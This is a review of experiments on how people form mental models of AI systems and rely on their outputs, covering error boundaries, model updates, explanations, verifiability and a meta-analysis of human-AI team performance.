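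People who had seen the video about machines were less likely to rely on such inconsistent responses. The video was relevant to the task because people who think of a response as generated text have a reason to take a contradiction seriously. In an earlier experiment with 470 people, those who watched the same video felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video, so a favourable attitude does not necessarily make people less careful. Relying less on inconsistent responses is not always an improvement, because half of these responses gave the right answer, as the researchers had intended.

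In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of final-year high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1 per cent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, students who read the text also rejected more of the correct advice. A general warning can have this effect because students learn from it that some answers are wrong but not which ones. To find out, they have to solve the puzzle or know which kinds of puzzle ChatGPT gets wrong.

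*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But a broad course can change several things at once, including how much students know about how the model works and how often they check its answers.

Relevance plausibly explains the different results, but the experiments also differed in their systems, tasks and measures. None of them varied the relevance of the lesson, as Kieras did when he taught some people the panel's connections and others only the story and the physics. Researchers could test this with the writing assistant by showing two videos of equal length, one explaining that the filter lets mistakes through and the other explaining how developers train a language model. If relevance explains the difference, only the first video should reduce the number of mistakes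 that people accept.

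## Experiments on learning where the system fails

A person deciding whether to accept a system's output may not need to know how the system works if she knows which cases it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that this knowledge is critical to how well a person and an AI system perform together, and that most developers neglect it because they optimise only for accuracy. In their experiments, they tested whether people can learn from experience where a system fails, without a lesson or an explanation.

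### From inputs to trust

They describe the error boundary as a function that takes an input and the model's output, and returns "true" if the output is right and "false" if it is wrong. The user's mental model of the boundary is another function:

m: x′ → {trust, distrust}

Here x′ is the features of the case that the user can see, which may differ from those the model receives. For example, an applicant may tell the bank clerk that he works only in summer, while the loan model has no field for this. Wherever the clerk's function disagrees with the true one, she either accepts a wrong output or spends effort replacing a right one.

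For this decision, knowing where the system fails can be more useful than knowing how it works. A clerk who has memorised the points table can predict every output and still accept all the wrong ones, whereas one who knows only that the model misjudges seasonal workers can decide those applications herself. The advantage of knowing how the system works is that people can foresee errors. The physician who saw the asthma term in the pneumonia model could foresee one before it harmed anyone, whereas people who learn from experience where a system fails have to see some errors first.

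### Marvin and the small circles

Bansal and colleagues built a game in which players could improve only by learning when an AI assistant was wrong. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line, and the assistant, called Marvin, says whether each one is defective. The player either accepts Marvin's answer or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and computing earns nothing. Accepting therefore pays on average only if the chance that Marvin is right exceeds 16/(16 + 4), or 80 per cent. The researchers generated the correct labels at random so that players could not learn to spot defects themselves. Marvin was simulated, and its errors followed a rule the researchers had set.

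Twenty-five online workers played each version of the game. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She then lost more on small blue circles and learned to override him on those too. Only after another mistake on a red one did she act as if colour made no difference. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. Her early mental model was too narrow, but people can also form one that is too broad and distrust all small objects.

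On average, workers moved closer to the best possible score as they played. However, the researchers excluded the quarter of workers with the lowest scores to remove people who weren't trying. This would also remove people who tried and failed to learn, so the averages probably make the task look easier than it was.

Three things affected how well people did:

- **Parsimony**, or how simple the rule is. Workers scored higher if Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than if he failed on two, such as red squares and small circles.
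- **Randomness.** A rule was harder to learn if Marvin was sometimes right on the objects it covered. A single success on a small circle can persuade a player to give up a rule that is nearly correct.
- **The number of visible features.** Scores generally fell as this number rose. With three features of two values each, there are 12 possible rules of the form "red and square". With six features there are 60.

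The clerk's boundary is simple, but it is random because the model is right on 10 of the 25 seasonal workers and wrong on 5 of the other 75 applicants. Such randomness can arise because the outcome is partly unpredictable or because the cases differ in some way the person cannot see.

The game is easier than most work. Its compute button never fails, so a player only needs to know when Marvin errs, while the clerk also has to know whether her own judgement is any better. The objects have three features with two values each, which makes only eight kinds. By round 45 a player has probably seen each kind several times and may just remember which ones cost her money. The game therefore shows that people can learn from feedback where a system fails, but it is weaker evidence that they can apply this to new kinds of cases.

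### When an update moves the boundary

In a companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) consider what happens when the developer replaces the model. In their example, a doctor has learned over a year that she can trust a 95 per cent accurate system on elderly patients. Its successor is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor, who doesn't know this, keeps trusting it.

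They measure the compatibility of an update as a fraction:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

An update with no new errors scores 1. The invented loan model shows what the score measures and what it leaves out. Suppose the bank can choose among three updates, each of which gets 85 of 100 applications right instead of 80. The clerk still decides the 25 seasonal applications herself, getting 20 right, and accepts the model's output on the rest.

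| Loan model | Right on 25 seasonal workers | Right on 75 others | C | Clerk and model together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 70 | – | 90 |
| Update with new errors on the others | 24 | 61 | 0.89 | 81 |
| Update with new errors on seasonal workers | 15 | 70 | 0.89 | 90 |
| Update with no new errors | 10 | 75 | 1.00 | 95 |

If the new errors fall among the applicants on whom she trusts the model, the bank makes nine fewer correct decisions even though the model is more accurate. She would now do better to accept every output, but she has not been told so. The update in the third row has the same compatibility score (the new version is right on 71 of the 80 cases the old version got right) but does no harm, because its new errors affect only applicants whom she judges herself. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors where a particular user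 trusts the system. Developers seldom know each user's mental model, so C is a substitute that treats all new errors alike.

To see how people cope, the researchers had workers label 150 objects with Marvin and raised its accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent halfway through. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for instance, it now failed only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. This second group scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent, while the first group scored higher. Scores settled again as people learned the new rule. The drop was thus largely due to relearning, which will matter most for products that change often.

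Ordinary training does not prevent updates that introduce errors on cases the old version got right. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved performance on every task, but compatibility (C) ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Performance was measured by how well a classifier ranked cases by risk, so some of the later classifiers may not have given more correct answers. Adding a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right raised compatibility, with little loss of performance at first and larger losses as compatibility rose further.

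A team can therefore do better with a less accurate model, at least until people have learned the errors of the model that replaces it. Training such a model on purpose has proved difficult. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of a team in which a simulated user accepts confident outputs and solves the other cases alone. They tested two types of classifier on each of four real datasets, and in all eight comparisons the resulting decisions had a lower payoff than with ordinary training. No people took part, so this is evidence about the training method and does not contradict the results with Marvin.

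### A failure that no human would make

Marvin failed on visible combinations such as small circles, and its players had no reason to expect anything else. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) studied people who had 50 to 100 hours of experience in the strategy game StarCraft II and firm ideas about how a computer player behaves. In a small custom version of the game, participants defended a base with groups of marines and could hand some of them over to an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning. The researchers had planted failures that made the agent perform badly in about a third of the attacks. For example, the agent stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd.

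Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its actions. Their mental models and results improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement before them. Participants became better at choosing when to use the agent. Many also worked around its failures, for example by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter. Like the shortcuts people found on Kieras and Bovair's control panel, these workarounds are good evidence of understanding, because participants had to infer a new action from what they knew about the failure.

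The explanations always came after people had practised, so practice may have contributed to the gain. An experimenter also gave people a lot of help, leading them through the interface, having them read explanations aloud and say what each meant, and showing them contrasting examples of good and bad play. Even so, some participants rejected correct explanations that they had understood, because they thought no human would fail in that way. Others decided after a few failures that the agent was terrible and avoided it. Many attributed its behaviour to human motives, such as fear of big enemies, when it was only attacking whatever was nearest.

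The rule about the odd number of marines is as short as the rule about small circles, but hardly anyone would think to count marines. A short rule is therefore not enough, since people also have to consider the right features. Some systems have no short rule to find. Druce and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. When they marked parts of the board as already visited, which also happens in normal play, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good actions for familiar situations and had learned nothing general that an explanation could describe.

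### First impressions and expectations

People who judge an agent by its first few failures give early evidence too much weight. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, varied whether people first saw the strengths or the weaknesses of an AI system that explained its outputs. Those who saw it succeed early estimated its performance more accurately, but they also tended to rely on it too much. A person can evidently have a good idea of how often a system is right and still accept its wrong outputs.

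People's expectations of an AI system also matter before they have seen any of its output. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The AI systems were language models of the time (versions of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT). Without feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions in 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics than a person's.

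Two thirds of the participants were told the true scores after every set. They corrected most of their error within four to six sets, or about 50 to 70 questions, and changed little after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than they rated people with similar scores. Some of their original expectation therefore remained, even though learning a few averages from complete and immediate feedback is much easier than learning an error boundary.

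### How people generalise about language models

Users can't try out a language model on every kind of question, so they have to generalise from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this process the human generalisation function. The function takes a question x′, the model's answer to x′ and another question x, and returns the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly.

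Their argument about capable models depends on people choosing what to use a model for. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model correctly answers every question the first does, and more. After a short trial, a user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all of maths. She then gives the first model 100 arithmetic questions, and the second 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus.

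With Marvin's payoffs, the first model earns 100 × 4 = 400 cents, and the second earns 200 × 4 − 100 × 16 = −800 cents. If an error cost only 1 cent, the second would earn 700 cents, more than the first. The more capable model does worse only because its pattern of success misleads the user and errors are expensive.

Vafa and colleagues measured how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They changed nothing for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers then favoured pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT to predict these changes. Its predicted probability of a change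 was higher after a wrong answer (0.46) than after a right one (0.32).

Finally, they compared the estimated beliefs with the real answers of eight models. The score is higher when people believe right answers and doubt wrong ones, and wrong answers count for more when mistakes are more serious. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 (from 2023) scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99 per cent sure it is right, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379.

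This reversal is much smaller than the summary "more capable models can do worse" suggests. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. By this estimate, people gave both models a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions the models got wrong. The gap between the two models could well be sampling noise, because each score is based on 500 sampled pairs. GPT-4's lower error rate also barely raises its score. The calculus example proves that the effect is possible, but these data do not show that cautious users would have been better off with Alpaca.

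The evidence is stronger that people's generalisations about a system can be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football team but then failed on an almost identical problem. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

### Errors on easy tasks

AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard, an unevenness researchers call the jagged frontier. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users trust such a system less, as might be expected, with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

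Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to more complex diagrams with branches. The experiment randomly varied whether they saw it fail on one, three or five diagrams, and whether those were the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth. They saw the results of their own attempts only at the end.

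| Errors seen in ten attempts (Anthis and colleagues) | Mean bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents |

Bids fell only slightly as errors rose. If participants had trusted the error rates and expected to write good instructions, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. People may have doubted their own instructions, disliked the gamble or thought ten examples too few to judge from, and each would make the difference in bids smaller.

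Whether people had seen the tool fail on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to their bids, which averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones (p = .16). The researchers had expected a larger effect, partly because an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues had found that people think a model is less accurate if it errs on easy tasks. The researchers suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, much as they accept that a calculator can multiply but not talk.

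However, an average bid shows how much people rely on the tool, not whether they rely on it for the right diagrams. Someone who has learned that it fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those than for complex ones, but her average could be the same as that of someone who has learned the opposite, or nothing. Comparing bids for simple and complex diagrams within each group would test whether people had learned where the tool fails.

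### Which sentence did the system get wrong?

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its 45 participants heard short passages in French and read English translations by Whisper, a speech recognition and translation system from 2022. They could have individual sentences replaced by a professional translation. A language model, Mistral-7B, then answered a question about each passage from the English text alone. For a correct answer, participants earned 12 points minus an equal share for each sentence replaced, so in a four-sentence passage, replacing one left 9 points and replacing all four left none. They lost 6 points if the answer was wrong.

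Participants had to find the critical mistake in a passage they had not seen before. They could not succeed by knowing the subject, because the language model gave the answers. Of the 16 translations, 11 contained an error that led to a wrong answer. Participants averaged 45 points in total, compared with −6 for never intervening and 0 for replacing everything. If every passage had four sentences and each of the 11 faulty translations had one critical mistake, replacing two random sentences in every passage would earn a total of 30 points on average. Participants therefore knew something about where Whisper fails, but much less than they could have used.

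People who knew more French scored higher, with fluent speakers averaging 57 points, intermediate speakers 40.5 and those with basic French 38.5. Over the 16 questions, fluent and intermediate speakers improved, while people with basic French protected themselves by replacing more and more sentences. The easiest errors to learn were incomplete or unnatural English and words that Whisper had misheard. The hardest were those linked to the topic. Whisper did worse on sport than on science, but few people made use of this, even though they knew every passage would be about one or the other.

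The researchers also gave two thirds of the participants extra information, either a transcript of what the system had heard or highlighting on passages that another model had flagged as wrong.

| Information shown, 15 people each (Han and colleagues) | Mean total score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| With a transcript of the French | 49.8 | 68.0% |
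| With likely errors highlighted | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Highlighting led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people replaced whatever it marked, including sentences that did not matter. It would have appeared the most helpful if the experiment had measured only accuracy. The transcript seemed to help intermediate speakers and hinder fluent ones, perhaps because the fluent speakers listened less carefully. Each combination of explanation and language level included only four to seven people, so a larger study is needed to test this pattern.

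### Rare, hidden and unfamiliar errors

In all the experiments where people learned from practice, they soon found out how a decision had turned out. To learn where a system fails, people need this feedback on the outputs they reject as well as those they accept. A player who presses Marvin's compute button earns nothing whether he was right or wrong, so she can't learn from her earnings alone that she distrusts him too much. The clerk has the same problem with rejected applicants, who never get the chance to repay. If seasonal workers are among them, the records contain no sign of the error, and years of experience may only strengthen her confidence in the model.

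Users also have to see the feature that the errors depend on. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to approve or abort simulated Mars landings with advice from a scripted "AI Mission Computer". In one phase, with 90 participants, the computer was right in only 60 per cent of cases and failed under one condition that participants had not been told about. Those who first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry were better at telling when the computer was wrong than those who went straight to charts of the proposed flight path.

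Rare errors are hard to learn from even with perfect feedback. At Marvin's initial error rate of 20 per cent, a player sees about nine errors in 45 rounds. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, she has a 64 per cent chance of seeing no errors in 45 rounds and would need about 900 to see nine. More accurate systems therefore give people fewer errors to learn from, although each remaining error may be just as harmful. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of error affect people who work with AI.

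Developers can test a system on far more cases than any user will meet, so they could tell users where it tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls these statements behavior descriptions. They would help most with errors that are rare or that users never discover in their work. But users have to be able to recognise when a description applies to the case in front of them, and they have to believe it. Some of the StarCraft players understood exactly when their agent would fail but still dismissed the explanation because a human would not have failed there.

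## Decision experiments: when explanations reduce errors

In a decision experiment, people see a system's output, often with an explanation, and then give their own final answer. Researchers count how many of these answers are right. This is closer to real work than asking people to predict the output, but the accuracy figure combines how often people accept right outputs with how often they reject wrong ones.

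### Two ways to be right

If there are only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong output automatically ends up with the right one. The accuracy of the person and the system together is then

joint accuracy = a × P(accept when right) + (1 − a) × P(reject when wrong)

where a is the system's own accuracy. For the loan model, a = 0.8. Suppose the clerk no longer accepts everything, and the bank tries two new kinds of explanation.

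| What the clerk sees | Accepts when right | Rejects when wrong | Right decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 95% | 30% | 76.0 + 6.0 = 82.0 |
| Explanation that only makes her more willing to accept | 98% | 15% | 78.4 + 3.0 = 81.4 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 93% | 60% | 74.4 + 12.0 = 86.4 |

If an explanation raises acceptance of right outputs by x points and of wrong outputs by y points, joint accuracy changes by a·x − (1 − a)·y. At a = 0.8, the explanation lowers joint accuracy only if y is more than four times x, as in the second row (x = 3, y = 15). If both rise by the same amount, joint accuracy improves whenever the system is right more than half the time. An explanation can therefore raise joint accuracy just by persuading people to accept more outputs, even if they learn nothing from it.

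Persuasion alone cannot raise accuracy above the system's, because a clerk who accepts everything scores 80. To beat the system at a = 0.8, she has to reject wrong outputs at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones. When she sees only the output, she rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, so she is six times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one.

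When a task has more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong output may still choose another wrong answer. The last term of the formula must therefore be the probability that the user rejects the wrong output and finds the right answer.

### Who would have agreed anyway?

Experiments can report overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of right outputs that a person rejects. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten used such measures. However, these measures can't distinguish a person who relied on a right output from one who already had the same opinion.

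Another ten experiments used an approach Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. People answer before and after they see the system's output, and the researchers consider only the cases where the first answer differed from that output. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep the right answer when the system was wrong. The remaining two experiments tested whether the system's influence on people's decisions was helpful or harmful overall.

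Suppose the clerk, who is right in 75 of 100 cases on her own, answers every application before seeing the model's output. Her first answers are right on 64 of the 80 applications that the model gets right, and on 11 of the 20 that it gets wrong. After seeing the outputs, she corrects 12 of her 16 wrong answers where the model is right, and keeps 6 of her 11 right answers where it is wrong. Her relative AI reliance is 12/16, or 75 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 6/11, or 55 per cent. She still makes 64 + 12 + 6 = 82 right decisions. Her 95 per cent acceptance of right outputs covers 76 cases, including 64 in which her first answer already agreed with the model.

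These measures require people to give a first answer, and committing to one may change how they use the output. The measures also don't show why someone switches answers. The clerk might change hers because she has spotted her own mistake or because she usually gives in.

### Explanations against a confidence score

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the system alone would have done better than people did with its help. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the system alone 87.0 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent. Because the system was so much more accurate than people, accepting more of its outputs was bound to improve their decisions.

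The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive and to answer questions from the American law school admission test. It was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Except for an unaided group, everyone saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, which was its estimate of the chance that it was right. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the test questions.

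Every group that had the system's help did better than either people or the system alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score alone. For beer reviews, people's accuracy was 82 per cent without help, 89 per cent with the confidence score, and 88 per cent when the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the effect of the highlighting, calculated from the reported figures, runs from −2.5 to +0.6 percentage points. A useful benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for this task and this kind of highlighting.

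On beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer were more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the second row of the clerk's table. The law questions show how this can happen. One of the researchers wrote an argument for each possible answer in the same style, so wrong recommendations came with arguments as polished as those for right ones. Such arguments give people a reason to accept an answer but little help in checking it.

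Book reviews were an exception, where the highlighting improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the system was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest they noticed the system's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed less with uncertain recommendations, but their final decisions were no better, since people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer.

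The confidence score is much simpler than an explanation, but unlike highlighted words, it indicates how likely a particular output is to be wrong. Some participants turned it into a rule, such as accepting anything above 85 per cent. Such a rule is a belief about the system's error boundary, but people can apply it only while the score is on the screen.

### When people prefer the less useful explanation

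In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether researchers can find the best explanation with a prediction task or a questionnaire. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right on 18 of 24 photographs. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of meals that it considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

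In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation in turn, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

| Result (Buçinca and colleagues) | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
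| Preferred by people who predicted | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people who judged the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Right judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Only the last row shows a significant difference in performance. The prediction task did not reveal this difference, and people who judged the meals missed more errors with the explanation they preferred and trusted. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

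Little of this would appear in an overall accuracy figure. The formula gives 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 63 = 74.3 per cent with similar meals and 0.75 × 81 + 0.25 × 48 = 72.8 per cent with ingredients. Explanations of either kind raised accuracy to 74 per cent, from 68 per cent with the recommendation only, but the AI alone would have scored 75 per cent. By this measure the people added nothing, even though some of them caught most of the AI's errors.

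The study is weaker evidence against prediction tests in general. People could see the explanation while they predicted the AI's answer, which Hase and Bansal's procedure rules out, so the task measured how well they could read an explanation more than what they had learned about the AI. The study does show that explanations with equal scores on such a task may not help equally with decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who judged the meals avoided the effort of going through the ingredients because they could answer without it, whereas people who predicted the AI's answer had to go through them.

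### The price of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, not always consciously, among accepting the AI's output, checking it and doing the task alone. They weigh the effort each option takes against how likely it is to give the right answer. In this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough compared with the alternatives, and many earlier experiments found no effect because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to estimate the calories in a meal saves little effort by adding up the AI's estimates for each ingredient.

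Their framework also implies that accurate systems encourage overreliance. If a system has accuracy a and a right answer is worth v, checking perfectly gains an average of only (1 − a) × v per answer over accepting everything. At a = 0.8 and 10 cents per right answer, the gain is 2 cents. At a = 0.99, it is a tenth of a cent, which justifies almost no checking effort.

They tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had achieved alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the path passed through a wall.

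In the first experiment, 340 people worked with or without the highlighted path. Without it, overreliance rose as the mazes grew from small to medium. The path made no notable difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected one on medium mazes. On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Large mazes take a long time to solve, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is still fairly easy.

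The later experiments varied other parts of the calculation. Explanations that were harder to use, such as a path given in words ("left, up, right, up"), reduced overreliance less. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on those for harder mazes.

### Answers that an explanation cannot settle

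A maze suits this account well because anyone can see whether a path is valid. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that answers in most tasks in this research are harder to check. It argues that an explanation helps people and a system achieve complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the system's answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached that answer.

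They compare the maze with mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. To decide whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two connected points match, a computer may have to search through an enormous number of combinations. If someone supplies a colouring, the computer only has to check each connection once. Similarly, a highlighted path makes a maze solution easy to check, and a passage from a trusted encyclopedia lets the reader check the answer to a factual question. But finding an error may not reveal the right answer. If the highlighted path goes through a wall, the person knows that the path is wrong but still has to find the right exit.

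The clerk's points table doesn't allow this kind of check. She can confirm that the model added up 24 + 4 − 4 − 18 correctly, but not that the applicant would fail to repay. Predictions of reoffending or income have the same problem. Explanations of these predictions usually list the features that counted most, and a user may feel reassured for no good reason if the list matches what she already believes.

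To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the system's recommendation and whether people and the system together did better than either alone (complementary performance). Neither was true of 21 results, and both were true of five. The other three, including two from the study with beer reviews and law questions, showed complementary performance without verification, but people had also achieved it with just the recommendation and confidence score.

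The division is striking, but Fok and Weld made it after the results were published, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. The five successes came from mazes, trivia, factual questions and multiple-choice questions, which differ from loans and criminal justice in many ways besides verifiability. Only an experiment that varied verifiability within a single task could separate its effect from those of the other differences. The trivia success is also in doubt, because Bansal and colleagues, a group that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that experiment among those without complementary performance.

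The two accounts are mostly compatible. An impossible check is in effect one that takes infinite effort. People could also verify the paths in the small mazes, but the explanation still did not reduce overreliance, so it is not enough for a check to be possible. The effort it takes also matters, which Fok and Weld acknowledge when they say that verification has to be efficient.

The accounts differ more clearly in what they predict about incentives. Higher stakes should make people more careful in any task if they overrely because checking isn't worth the effort, but can't help much if they have no way to check. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed a bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with recommendations from MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network from 2018. The network was right on 28 of the 40 images, and participants received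 no explanations. About half the participants learned that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The others learned that it was life-threatening and that the bonus was £4.50, with a higher accuracy target.

| Median (Johnson) | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 61% | 67% | .51 |
| Relative self-reliance | 42% | 33% | .054 |

People with more at stake accepted significantly more of the wrong recommendations and were no more accurate. They also took longer, but in Johnson's statistical model, extra time helped only the other group keep a correct first judgement. This contradicts the idea that people lack only effort. It is still compatible with the maze result, where more money reduced overreliance, because extra effort in a maze lets people check the answer definitively. With ambiguous images, it may only give people longer to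 doubt themselves. The raised-stakes group had a larger bonus, a frightening disease and a harder target, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these had the effect.

### Persuasive explanations from a language model

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer, which makes the difference between persuasion and verification more important. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which 320 people used predictions by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Half judged from census records whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether a school student would pass. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

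The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow GPT-4o more often and decide less accurately. Explanations changed how often people followed it, but only the neutral ones made them follow it significantly more often than the prediction alone did (p = .03). The effect seemed to weaken with the most persuasive text, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .44).

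More reliance on a system that is usually right ought to raise accuracy a little. GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time, so if people had followed both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, the expected gain would be 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. With 80 people per type of explanation and 20 decisions each, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. But an exploratory analysis found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more, which would cancel part or all of the gain. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than people who also saw an explanation.

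About 30 per cent of the people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than GPT-4o on the same cases, compared with 23 per cent of those who saw persuasive text. This difference was not significant, and a person making only 20 decisions can beat the model by luck. Marusich and colleagues found no reason to expect different results with text that newer models wrote from the same prompts, but they did not test that text on people.

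### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 comparisons from more than 100 experimental studies. It measures effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 points, the second effect would be a loss of 2.3 points.

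The human–AI combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. A later summary by the same researchers lists human ability, AI ability and task type as the factors that helped account for the results, and does not include explanations.

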